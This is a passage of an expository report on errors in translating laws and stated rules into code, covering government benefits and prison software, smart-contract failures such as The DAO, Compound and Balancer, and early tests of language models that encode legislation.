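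The speed-limit experiment probably produced both mistakes and legitimate disagreement. It is hard to argue that anyone intended a separate ticket for every sensor reading, but officials could reasonably disagree about whether to overlook driving three miles per hour over the limit. Vernie and Grabmair suggest a practical way to tell the two apart. They have a language model turn selected disagreements into short factual scenarios, so that a legal expert can judge a concrete case without reading the formal versions.

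## Errors found in government software that applies the law

The teams in the bankruptcy experiment had little experience with legal software and no real users. Tax offices and benefits agencies employ professional programmers and testers, and millions of people might notice if they received the wrong amount. Researchers can check how well official software follows the law by encoding the same law from scratch and comparing the two versions.

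### A language with exceptions built in

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for writing software that applies the law. A Catala file contains the text of the statute, and the encoder writes the code for each paragraph right after it. A lawyer can then check the code against the text, and a programmer knows which lines to change when the legislature amends a paragraph.

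Statutes usually state a general rule first and add the exceptions later, sometimes pages later. Most programming languages put the special cases first. Catala keeps the statute's order and lets the encoder mark a later definition as an exception to an earlier one.

The main example in the paper is section 121 of the US tax code, on profits from selling a home. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit from income tax if the seller owned the home, and lived in it as a principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the exemption to $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the limit to $500,000 for a married couple filing a joint tax return, provided that at least one spouse meets the ownership condition, both meet the residence condition, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years. In simplified form, the limit looks like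 this in Catala:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Suppose a couple sell their home at a profit of $300,000. If both lived there for three years, the limit is $500,000 and they owe no tax. If only one of them lived there, paragraph (A) does not apply. Paragraph (B) then adds up the limits each spouse would have if unmarried, which are $250,000 for one and nothing for the other, so $50,000 of the profit is taxable. An encoder who stopped reading at (b)(1) would wrongly tax $50,000 in the first case too.

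Behind the scenes, Catala turns each definition into an expression of the form

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c : v⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, c is the condition for the general rule and v is the value the general rule gives. The program looks at the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value. If none applies, the result is v when c is true and empty when c is false. If two or more apply and the encoder has not ranked them, the program stops with an error. In many other languages, whichever test came first would win without any warning. Catala therefore exposes one kind of silent divergence, but it cannot notice an exception that the encoder left out.

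Merigoux and colleagues also used a proof assistant to prove that the central step of Catala's compiler preserves a program's meaning. The proof is a form of verification, so it does not show that anyone has interpreted section 121 correctly.

To write the code, the team had to settle points that the statute leaves implicit. They set two years at 730 days, following a Treasury regulation, and recorded ownership and residence separately because the two periods need not overlap. Small errors are easy to make even in a section as well studied as this one. In a talk the following year, *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, Merigoux (2022) first sketched the rule with a test for *more than* two years, although the statute requires two years "or more". Under that test, a seller who had owned the home for exactly two years would lose the exemption. The sketch was only an illustration on a slide,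 and the Catala version later in the talk has the right comparison, but the mistake is the same as the missing equals sign in the household benefit.

### A missing exception in French family benefits

For a larger test, Merigoux and colleagues encoded all of France's family benefits, which are defined in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their results matched those of the government's online simulator on some test cases.

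The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read the source code in OpenFisca, a free platform that the French government developed for writing rules as code. The benefit is lower for families above a certain income, but under article L755-12 this reduction does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The team found that the OpenFisca code omitted this exception, so it would have calculated too low a benefit for such a family if its income was high. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error after the team reported it.

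The test cases missed this error because none combined a single child, an overseas address and a high income. Merigoux later said in a talk that test cases work well for standard situations but can't easily cover all the exceptions.

The paper describes the error as a bug in the official implementation, which could mislead readers. The finding does not show that any family received the wrong payment, because the simulator only estimates benefits and the national family benefits fund, CNAF, calculates the actual payments with other software. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) also describes the simulator's source code as not public, so the website may not have run exactly the code that the team read.

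### Unnoticed choices in French housing benefits

Payment software is much harder to examine. French housing benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about 18 billion euros a year. CNAF calculates them with Cristal, a system from about 1997 written in the old programming language COBOL, and with newer Oracle software. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, found the published COBOL code unreadable, and CNAF had not published the Oracle code. So they wrote their own encoding of the rules, which took about 170 hours, and interviewed ten officials at the ministries that supervise CNAF.

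In *Rules, Computation and Politics*, they sort the programmers' unnoticed choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization", or making something disappear from view. The examples in their talk are choices that show up in the forms claimants fill in:

- A form asks for a child's date of conception, probably because this makes the calculation easier. Claimants have to disclose medical information for the programmers' convenience.
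- The form simplifies the claimant's family situation, which could confuse people about what to enter.
- In a borderline case between two kinds of housing benefit, the software favors the claimant, possibly without anyone having noticed.

The examples include no figures for how many people each choice affected or how much money was involved, so they show how such choices arise but not how much the choices matter.

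*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes how Florida accepted applications for public assistance only online. In 2005, the form had no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed them to apply, and caseworkers could not overrule the form. Florida agreed to change the system after a legal challenge. Software can thus treat every application it receives correctly and still be unfaithful to the law, because it can prevent people from applying when the law allows them to.

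The French team also found mistakes in the legal texts. A ministerial order gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47, and an order lacked a table of parameters that the calculation needed. The government corrected both in July 2022. Someone who encoded the first order exactly as written would have used nearly eight times the intended amount.

The intent behind these benefits also depends partly on the software. When CNAF reports that it cannot implement a regulation, the supervising ministries, which have no access to its code, rewrite the regulation.

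### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which determines who qualifies for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into decision tables, which served as the formal specification, and a contractor built the engine, the program that applies them.

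By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, according to Citron, who relied largely on the state's own notes about corrections to the tables. Some were too strict and others too generous:

| What the law provides | What CBMS did |
|---|---|
| Women with breast or cervical cancer can get Medicaid without meeting certain income and asset limits | Applied the limits and refused them |
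| A drug conviction does not bar a person from food stamps unless the court found misuse of food stamps | Cut off people with past drug problems |
| Telephone charges count as an expense when a household applies for food stamps | Rejected phone bills |
| College students generally have to work 20 hours a week to get food stamps | Paid students who worked less |

Citron attributes such errors partly to programmers' lack of policy knowledge and partly to the complexity of the rules. For example, federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, but the limit has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to encode only the three-month limit.

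Colorado's system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. Not all of the errors came from the rules, since caseworkers also make mistakes. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that workers had to go through as many as 80 screens for one moderately complex application and copy data by hand. It also reports that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps.

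CBMS failed so badly that people noticed quickly. Claimants sued, newspapers reported on individual cases, and a 2005 review by the consulting firm Deloitte found 175 defects in the Medicaid rules alone. A newspaper described the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors. Anyone who later compared those records with the rules would have found false data that existed only because the rules had been mistranslated.

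### Early releases from Washington's prisons

Prisoners in Washington State can shorten their sentences by behaving well. State law limits this "good time" to about a third of the base sentence and allows none on an enhancement, which is extra time a court adds for aggravating factors such as using a firearm. In July 2002, the state Supreme Court ruled in *In re King* that the Department of Corrections also had to count good time that prisoners had earned in jail before sentencing.

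The Washington State Department of Corrections reprogrammed its computer system to comply. According to the department's *Good Time Compliance Computation Q&A* (2015), the new code performed steps in the wrong order. For prisoners with enhancements, it credited too much good time and did not properly apply the cap.

Nobody noticed the error for ten years, until the family of an assault victim complained in December 2012 that the attacker's release date looked too early. The sentence was six months for the assault and twelve for an enhancement, so time off for good behavior could shorten it by about two months at most. When staff calculated the release date by hand, it moved back 45 days, from 5 February to 22 March 2013.

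The error was now known, but it continued for another three years. The Washington Governor's Office's *Department of Corrections* (2016), written by lawyers the governor hired to investigate, describes what happened. A state attorney advised the department to recalculate this one prisoner's date by hand but said it could wait for the software fix for everyone else. Staff estimated that the fix would take about 36 hours of work, then postponed it 16 times and finished it in January 2016.

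The investigators estimated that there were up to 2,176 early releases before December 2011 and 1,137 after that. About a quarter of the earlier group may have left on the right date, for instance because they had lost good time for misconduct, so the total is between roughly 2,800 and 3,300. The Washington State Department of Corrections' *Sentencing Calculation Error 2015* reports a file-by-file review of 1,530 releases from the last four years. In 399 of these cases, the prisoner had no time left to serve when released. The release dates were wrong by 59 days on average. The department identified 116 people to return to prison, 30 of whom had an arrest or a criminal charge from the period when they should still have been in prison.

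Pacholke, the department's head, told state senators in *Sentencing Recalculation* (2016) that prisoners with enhancements made up about 3 percent of all releases. If a quarter of them left on time anyway, a little over 2 percent of all release dates were wrong. Someone who calculated 100 randomly chosen release dates by hand would have had almost a 90 percent chance of including at least one wrong date. The error was not especially hard to find for someone who understood the court's ruling better than the programmers had.

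### Medicaid renewals by household

States have to check periodically whether people on Medicaid still qualify. Federal regulations require them to try existing records first, such as wage data, and to do so separately for each person. They may ask for a form only from those whose records don't settle the matter. In August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the program, warned states that some of them were checking whole households instead. It set out the rule and the error in CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023). (CHIP is a related program for children.)

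Write E(i) for "the records show that person i still qualifies" and R(i) for "the state renews person i's coverage without a form". For a household of n people who are all enrolled, the law and the faulty systems differed as follows:

law: R(i) = E(i)

faulty systems: R(i) = E(1) and E(2) and … and E(n)

In a family with an income of 190 percent of the federal poverty level, for example, the parents may no longer qualify, because most states set the limit for adults at 133 percent or lower. The children almost certainly still qualify, because all but two states cover children up to at least 200 percent. The law requires the state to renew the children's coverage automatically. The faulty systems instead sent the family a form that asked about everyone. If the parents did not return it, perhaps because they knew they earned too much, the children lost their insurance too.

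The two formulas give the same result for anyone who lives alone and for any household in which everybody qualifies. A tester who used only such cases would have found nothing wrong.

CMS (2023) said in a press release that it believed several states' systems were "programmed incorrectly", which suggests a translation error rather than a deliberate policy. Its letter indicates that faulty office procedures may also have been involved. It is unclear how long the error had existed. During the pandemic, states received extra federal money on the condition that they kept people enrolled, so few people would have lost coverage because of a faulty renewal. The condition ended in 2023, and CMS learned of the problem that summer while overseeing the return to normal renewals.

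The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) ordered every state to test its renewal logic and report within two weeks. By late September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged the error, according to HFMA (2023), an association of healthcare finance managers. CMS (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage.

### Bad data and unlawful policies

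A computer can make the wrong decision about someone even when the encoder has made no mistake. Citron cites reports that the US "No Fly" program mislabeled about 1,500 airline travelers a week as terrorists because it matched names incorrectly.

A program can also use accurate data and do what officials want, but still break the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-known example. Australian law bases unemployment benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. To look for overpayments, the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly among the fortnights of the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and then lost their job would seem to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they had no income and properly claimed benefits. The government then demanded repayment.

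Australia's Robodebt scheme sent unlawful debt notices to more than 400,000 people. A 2023 royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The software departed from the statute because officials had specified the averaging, not because an encoder had misread the law, so better translation would not have helped. By contrast, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes wrong rules in US benefits systems more often to mistakes or inattention.

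These causes can be difficult to tell apart from the outside. CBMS kept no record of which facts and rules had led to each decision, so a claimant who lost food stamps could not easily find out whether the state had the wrong income on file or the wrong rule in its tables.

### Why these cases do not give an error rate

These cases cannot show how often rules are translated faithfully, because they give neither the total number of errors nor the total number of rules translated. Citron counts more than 900 incorrect rules in CBMS but does not compare them with the number of correct ones, and no one knows how many similar errors remain undiscovered in other systems.

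The known errors are also unlikely to be typical. Citron suspects that the incorrect rules in Colorado might have stayed hidden if the system had failed less catastrophically. Whether an error is discovered also depends on who benefits from it. Before 2002, Washington's prisons gave prisoners too little credit, and the question ended up in court. Afterwards they gave some prisoners too much, and nobody noticed until a victim's family did. Errors that cost the state a little and help the people they affect are probably the most underreported.

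In 2006, Colorado's state auditor reviewed a sample of benefit cases and found at least one error in 72 percent of the food stamp applications and 41 percent of the Medicaid cases. These are shares of cases, not of encoded rules, and they include mistakes in entering and processing data. Measuring how often the rules themselves are encoded wrongly would require an audit that draws a random sample of them and checks each one against the law.

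The Medicaid review comes closest to giving a rate of translation errors, because CMS asked every state about the same rule. CMS wrote to all 50 states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*. Thirty of these 53 governments, or 57 percent, acknowledged the error. However, the figure covers only one rule, which CMS picked because it already knew of problems. The 53 systems are also not independent, since states often hire the same contractors. Citron reports that one company, EDS, had Medicaid computer contracts in 20 states in 2007. The states also examined themselves, so some may have missed the error or been slow to admit it.

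### Rules as code in 2025 and 2026

If governments published their encoded rules, outsiders could look for errors before claimants ran into them, as the French researchers did with OpenFisca. Progress on publishing them has been uneven. By September 2024, OpenFisca had versions for seven countries besides France, including New Zealand, Senegal and Uruguay, according to Digital Government Hub. In France, more than 4.6 million visitors used the open-source benefits simulator Mes Aides between 2017 and 2019. In 2020, after a dispute over which agencies had authority to calculate benefits, the government merged it into the simulator without public source code.

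Colorado was still using CBMS at the end of 2025. *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (Colorado Center on Law and Policy, 2025) reports that Deloitte has maintained it since 2018, at a cost of at least $315 million by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly ordered a redesign of the whole benefits system, including a new arrangement of county offices by July 2028. The redesign is to replace the existing technology with modular software that uses published, open standards. These standards determine how the parts of a system fit together, so they won't by themselves let claimants read the eligibility rules.

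Other agencies may be moving further from rules that anyone can inspect. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that understaffed state agencies are experimenting with AI to administer benefits, and that one of them claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If the claim is true and nobody has written those rules down in a form people can read, an auditor would have no specification to compare with the law and could only test the system case by case.

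## Smart contracts compared with what their authors promised

Smart contracts are easier to check than benefits software, whose code researchers often cannot see. Both a smart contract's code and its developers' description of it are usually public. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) compared the two for the 50 initial coin offerings that raised the most money in 2017, about $2.6 billion in total.

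In an initial coin offering, a company sells digital tokens to fund a service it has not yet built. Cohney and colleagues compare this to Coca-Cola funding its first vending machines by selling the tokens that the machines would accept. Buyers risk the company issuing more tokens, which would make theirs worth less, or the founders selling their own tokens and leaving. Most projects therefore promised to cap the supply. Many also promised vesting, which means locking the insiders' tokens for months or years, and some promised burning, which means destroying tokens to make the rest scarcer. A smart contract can enforce all of these promises automatically.

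Five projects had no code that the researchers could read. For the other 45, they looked for each promise in the program:

| Promise | Projects that made it | Found in the code | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on supply | 40 | 29 | 11 (28%) |
| Burning | 19 | 12 | 7 (37%) |
| Vesting | 36 | 11 | 25 (69%) |

Of these 95 promises, 43 (45 percent) were not implemented in code. Twelve projects had code that let somebody change the contract after the sale, and only four of them had disclosed this to buyers. If such undisclosed powers also count as mismatches, 35 of the 49 projects the researchers could score had at least one mismatch.

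Cohney and colleagues read the code as a knowledgeable but busy investor would, so they may have missed some protections. The largest offerings are also not a random sample. But these figures are out of a known total, unlike the count of wrong rules in Colorado's benefits system.

### Translation errors and choices

A project can keep a promise without writing it into code, so the 45 percent is not a rate of translation errors. An appendix to *Coin-Operated Capitalism* quotes the projects' promises, many of which do not specify how the project will keep them. TenX, a payments company, promised that its employees' tokens would vest over four years as part of their pay, which an ordinary employment contract could enforce. But Monetha promised that unsold tokens would be "burned automatically by the smart contract", so a contract that did not burn them would be unfaithful to the promise as Monetha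 worded it.

Kin, a token from the makers of the Kik messaging app, shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a choice. The company promised to release its own 30 percent of the tokens in ten quarterly steps, and the code did this. It also promised that a foundation's 60 percent would enter circulation at 0.061 percent of the remainder per day, or about 20 percent a year. Cohney and colleagues found no code for that schedule. The developers clearly knew how to program vesting, so they probably didn't try to code the schedule and fail. They wrote that the daily releases would start "once the Rewards Engine is up and running", so they may have planned to program them later. In the meantime, whoever held the key to another contract controlled the tokens.

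The undisclosed powers to change a contract look more like deliberate choices, since someone has to write the upgrade mechanism. Polybius, a planned digital bank, told buyers that its team could change the contracts if two-thirds of the token holders' votes were in favor. But the code let the owner replace all the rules, and the new ones took effect after three days for everyone who had not opted out. A project can also acquire such a power without thinking about it. Some of the modifiable contracts carried copyright notices from the same firm, Ambisafe, which suggests that their developers had reused its code.

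Nine of the 45 projects never promised vesting, and Tezos announced that it would accept unlimited contributions. In these cases, code without vesting or a contribution cap is faithful to what the projects wrote, even if the deal is bad for buyers.

Code can also carry out a promise that was a bad idea. Paragon, which sold a token for the cannabis industry, promised to burn half of every transaction fee, and its contract did so. Cohney and colleagues modeled the fees and found that after enough transactions the fee would approach the number of tokens left, and the network would collapse. An auditing firm had certified that the code had no major flaws.

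### Business rules that nobody stated formally

Contracts can also include a rule but get it wrong. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 516 serious flaws from 2021 and 2022. Of these, 462 came from contests on Code4rena, where auditors compete for rewards by finding flaws before a contract goes live. The other 54 came from reports about contracts already in use. The researchers kept the 385 flaws that an ordinary user could exploit remotely, then checked whether any of 37 existing tools covered each flaw's type.

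About 80 percent of the flaws were of types that none of the tools covered (271 of 341 in the contests and 35 of 44 in live contracts). This estimate is generous to the tools because it assumes each one finds every flaw of the types it covers. Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (2023), ran five tools on contracts that attackers had robbed. The tools covered the type of flaw behind 32 of the 127 attacks but could have prevented only 11.

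Most tools look for operations that are suspicious in almost any program, such as a calculation whose result is too large to store. A payment formula is wrong only if it departs from the business rule behind it, and a tool can't check this until someone has stated the rule formally. For example, token owners can allow someone else to spend a certain number of their tokens, and the contract should subtract whatever that person spends from the allowance. A Redacted Cartel contract instead calculated the spender's new allowance from the recipient's allowance. Every operation was valid, and several rounds of auditing missed the mistake. A well-meaning hacker received $560,000 for reporting it.

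Zhang and colleagues use the term "erroneous accounting" for code that gets the formulas of a business model wrong, which is the category closest to a translation error. It made up 72 of the 271 contest flaws that the tools could not detect (27 percent), but only 3 of the 35 in live contracts (9 percent). The researchers suggest that the contests attract people with many kinds of expertise, who catch these errors before release. A smaller contest might have missed many of the accounting errors, since 59 percent of them were each reported by only one auditor.

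The 80 percent figure includes problems such as weak access controls, so it is not the share of flaws that are translation errors. It probably understates what the tools achieve, because developers may already have used them to find and fix the easier flaws before the contests. The tools also date from 2022 or earlier, before AI systems could infer the intended rule from a project's documentation.

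### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Its members voted on what to invest in, and a member who disagreed could split off and take their share of the money. The intended rule was that nobody could take out more than their share.

The contract sent the money first and reduced the member's balance afterwards. If the recipient was a program, it could request another withdrawal before the contract had recorded the first. On 17 June 2016 somebody used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. A security firm had reviewed the code, and five days before the theft the developers had assured members that this type of bug put no funds at risk.

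Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. Tools can now find it without information about the contract's purpose. All 11 attacks that Chaliasos and colleagues considered preventable were reentrancy attacks.

### A missing equals sign at Compound

Compound is a platform where people lend and borrow cryptocurrency through smart contracts, and it rewards both sides with a token called COMP. According to OpenZeppelin (2020), a security firm that audited the original reward system, each market is meant to receive a certain amount of COMP, which its users share in proportion to what they have lent or borrowed.

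To apply this rule, the contract keeps an index for each market that rises as the market pays out rewards. It also stores the value of the index when each user last received their rewards, and then calculates:

reward = user's balance × (market's index − user's index)

A market's index starts at a fixed value, s. Some users had joined a market before it had an index, so their stored index was 0. The contract was supposed to replace that 0 with s. In a market that had not yet paid any rewards, these users would then correctly receive balance × (s − s) = 0.

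The security firm BlockSec explains that the faulty version made this replacement only if the market's index was *greater than* s. In a market whose index was exactly s, the 0 remained, and the user received balance × (s − 0), an enormous unearned reward. Kurt Barry, an engineer at MakerDAO, called it "a tragic case of '>' instead of '>='", according to the crypto news site Rekt. The same mistake in the household benefit with its 1,000-euro limit affected one income in 2,000, but at Compound it affected six markets, and the boundary case was the normal one for their early users.

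An upgrade called Proposal 62 introduced the error on 29 September 2021, after holders of COMP had approved it by 729,781 votes to none. The proposal's text on the voting site Tally listed several older bugs that the upgrade would fix, including one that had given users rewards for periods before the reward rate was set. Voters therefore had a fairly clear written rule against such rewards, but the code they approved broke it on a much larger scale than the old bug had.

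Zhang and colleagues write that the bug survived nine rounds of auditing and formal verification. The platform's newsletter, Compound Digest, dates the bug to Proposal 62 in *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), so reviews of earlier versions could not have caught it. Rekt reports that Compound Labs, the company behind the platform, was credited with reviewing the new code.

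Published figures for the loss differ because they measure different things. Akin Gump's *DeFi $160 Million Coding Flaw* (2021) gives the most that users could have taken, while *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) gives an early estimate of what they did take. Two weeks after the upgrade, Compound Digest counted 163,000 COMP that users had returned and about 200,000 still missing. Blockworks, a crypto news outlet, valued the returned tokens at over $51 million, which would put the missing ones at roughly $60 million.

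Compound's founder pleaded with users to send the tokens back and threatened those who didn't. Within hours, someone proposed suspending all rewards, but withdrew the proposal because it would have disrupted other services that relied on the rewards. The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty upgrade.

### An equation that everyone believed

Barry's own employer had a similar surprise the following year, although it cost nothing. MakerDAO manages DAI, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a value of one dollar. Borrowers lock up collateral in a "vault" and receive newly created DAI as a loan. The developers expected the contracts always to satisfy what they called the Fundamental Equation of DAI:

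total DAI = debt owed by all vaults + debt that no vault backs

Barry and Kirstein report in *When Invariants Aren't* that people had known this equation since 2018 and even thought it could be proved mathematically. The proof failed when the team tried it with software from Certora, a firm that formally verifies smart contracts.

The trouble came from the way the contract stores debt. For each type of collateral, it keeps a base amount and a rate that grows with interest, and the debt is the product of the two. A base amount of 100 at 5 percent a year for two years is a debt of 100 × 1.05² = 110.25 DAI. A function that registers new types of collateral sets the rate to 1 if it is 0. This is safe as long as a rate of 0 always means that the type is new, but another function could reduce the rate of an existing type to 0. Registering that type again would bring back a debt of 100 DAI, although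 nobody had issued any DAI to match it.

No funds were at risk, because only MakerDAO's governance and contracts it trusted could call these functions. Barry and Kirstein announced that versions of DAI on other blockchains would include a fix.

The contracts had already been through formal verification with DappHub's *k-dss*, which specifies how each function should behave and checks the code against that. But every function can meet its own specification while two of them together break an equation about the whole system. The equation was exact and correctly expressed what the developers wanted, but for four years nobody had properly checked the code against it. Trail of Bits, a security firm that sells random testing, reports in *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) that finding the violation did not require a proof. The firm fed the contracts random sequences of operations and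 broke the equation in less than a minute.

### A proof of the wrong properties at Balancer

On 3 November 2025 attackers drained more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange where people trade cryptocurrencies against shared pools of money. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) traces the loss to a rounding rule. Converting one token's value into another's often requires rounding, and the usual rule is to round in the pool's favor. Balancer should therefore have rounded up the amount of a token that a trader requested before calculating the price, but the code rounded it down, so the trader paid slightly too little.

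The rounding error is negligible in an ordinary trade but not when the amounts are tiny. At an exchange rate of about 1.058, for example, 17 of the smallest units are worth 17.99, which the code rounded down to 17. The rounding therefore removed more than 5 percent of the value. The attackers created these conditions and repeated the error many times.

The developers knew that the code always rounded down. As Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) of OpenZeppelin point out, they wrote in a comment that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". An earlier version of the comment added that there would be no rounding error unless somebody redefined the scaling factor, the number by which the code multiplies each amount. In July and September 2021 the developers added new kinds of pool that redefined the factor to include exchange rates.

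Four firms had audited parts of Balancer. OpenZeppelin reviewed it before these pools existed or without covering them. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) recounts that the firm had reported the rounding problem in October 2021, but could not determine whether it was exploitable and rated its severity "undetermined". In September 2022, Trail of Bits reviewed the type of pool that attackers later drained, but the library containing the pricing arithmetic was out of scope.

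Certora spent the same summer on formal verification. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reports a proof that the contracts were correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the two companies had written. Two of the properties it proved concern the shares that a pool issues to its investors:

- The shares that all users hold never add up to more than the pool's total supply of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool.

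Both are sensible, but neither stops a trader from taking out more than they paid for. Certora had also replaced some of the pricing arithmetic with a simplified version to make the proofs manageable. Two separate reviews in 2022 therefore left out some or all of the calculations that contained the error.

With hindsight, Certora names two properties that would have exposed it. If a trader exchanges one token for another and then back again, they should never end up with more than they started with. And no operation should reduce the value of a share:

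assets after / shares after ≥ assets before / shares before

An ordinary investor could understand either rule, and neither mentions rounding. The proof held, but the properties were too weak, so this was a failure of validation rather than verification.

BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total loss at over $125 million, including losses at exchanges that had copied Balancer's code, and reports that about $45 million was recovered. A newer version of Balancer, which sets the rounding direction for every calculation, was not affected.

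### Sorting the losses

Some losses occur because the code departs from a correctly stated rule, and Compound is the clearest case. Others occur because the code follows stated rules that are inadequate. Balancer's loss is of this second kind if the standard is the set of properties that Certora proved. If the standard is the general rule that rounding should favor the pool, the code departed from it. Trail of Bits considers even that rule too simple, since it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong over a sequence of operations. The same loss can therefore count as a translation error or a bad specification, depending on which document one treats as the source text.

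Manipulated prices are another borderline case. They caused 12 of the 35 flaws in live contracts that Zhang and colleagues found existing tools could not detect. For example, a lending contract may let others take over a borrower's collateral once the debt exceeds 80 percent of the collateral's value. The developers mean its market value, but the code uses the current price on a single exchange, which a trader can briefly distort. The formula matches the written rule but uses a different value from the one the developers meant.

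Thefts using stolen keys are not translation errors. A contract that pays out on its owner's instructions works as intended, even though it will also pay a thief who has the owner's key. In a related case, the largest theft of 2025, thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by deceiving the people who approved its transfers. Trail of Bits describes it as a failure of operational security. The loss was about 12 times that at Balancer, so one such theft can determine what share of a year's losses comes from faulty code.

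Counts of attacks are steadier than sums of money, but researchers usually classify attacks by technical flaw, not by whether the code matched a stated rule. Chaliasos and colleagues started with 181 attacks and excluded 54 that did not involve errors in smart contracts or in the design of financial protocols. Of the remaining 127, 42 involved missing logic or a missing check, and 5 involved faulty logic. If all 47 were translation errors, they would make up 37 percent of the 127 attacks, or 26 percent of all 181. The true share is probably lower, since a check may be missing because nobody had thought of the rule. The attacks also predate 2023, so they don't include those on Balancer and Bybit.

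### "Code is law"

Some blockchain users reject the comparison because they consider the code to be the agreement and a whitepaper at most an informal summary of it. Their principle, "code is law", is a slogan from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who used it in 1999 to warn that software can regulate people's behavior much as law does. If they are right, whatever the program does is the intended answer, so a smart contract cannot be unfaithful.

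The DAO's terms came close to adopting this principle. Under them, the code defined the agreement, and no written explanation could add to it or change it. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, accordingly described the withdrawals as legitimate use of a feature. A serious argument for this position is that people who don't trust each other, or who live under different legal systems, may want an agreement that nobody can reinterpret later. They don't have such an agreement if a majority can undo a transaction because it dislikes the result.

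Most of Ethereum's users nevertheless decided that the intent mattered more. In July 2016 they switched to a modified version of the blockchain that returned The DAO's money. A minority refused and kept the original running as Ethereum Classic. The two groups disagreed about what should follow from the same code, which supports Grimmelmann's point that a program's meaning depends on agreement among its users.

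Later communities responded in much the same way. Compound's founder treated the surplus COMP as a mistake that users should return, and a later proposal would have recorded how much each of them owed. After the attack on Balancer, the operators of Berachain, one of the affected blockchains, halted their network to stop the thief from moving the money. But much of Compound's COMP was never returned, and money often stays where the code sent it even when nearly everyone agrees that the code was wrong.

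Courts have not settled whether a smart contract's code is the agreement. In 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from the platform Mango Markets by driving up the price of its token. He said he had only used the platform as designed. A New York jury convicted him in 2024. The following year the judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not shown that he made a false statement to a platform that ran automatically. The judge overturned the other convictions because the case belonged in a different court. Neither decision held that the code was the agreement.

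The principle is most plausible for people who have read the code and accepted it as binding. Few buyers in the coin offerings had done so. Cohney and colleagues found that four of the five most popular English-language sites that rated offerings did not analyze smart contract code at all, and the fifth paid it little attention. Part of Polybius's code was available only as machine instructions, which an investor would have had to pay a specialist to decipher. Tokens with coded vesting earned about the same returns as tokens whose vesting was promised only in writing. Buyers mostly relied on the written promises, so it is hard to argue that they agreed to the code instead.

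## Tests of language models that turn laws and policies into code

Encoding law by hand is slow. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) informally estimates that a proficient encoder gets through four or five pages a day. Language models can draft code much faster, and researchers have begun to test how well that code follows the law.

### The usual pipeline

Most systems go through some version of these five steps:

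1. A person or a search program selects the relevant provisions. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, had four models write rules for deciding whether a Korean company was a small or medium enterprise (SME) in a given year. The answer depends on an act, a decree, a table of revenue ceilings and several addenda, which are transitional provisions at the end of the decree.
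2. The model drafts something between the text and the code. For *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), ChatGPT-5 rewrote Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as if–then rules that lawyers could review. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, supplied part of this structure by telling the model which questions the program had to ask and which answers it could return.
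3. The model writes the code. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, gave GPT-4o a set of Python templates and three similar worked examples for each paragraph of law.
4. Someone runs the code on cases with known answers.
5. The model revises the code. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, had one prompt write the code and another score it on criteria such as logical completeness, for up to ten rounds.

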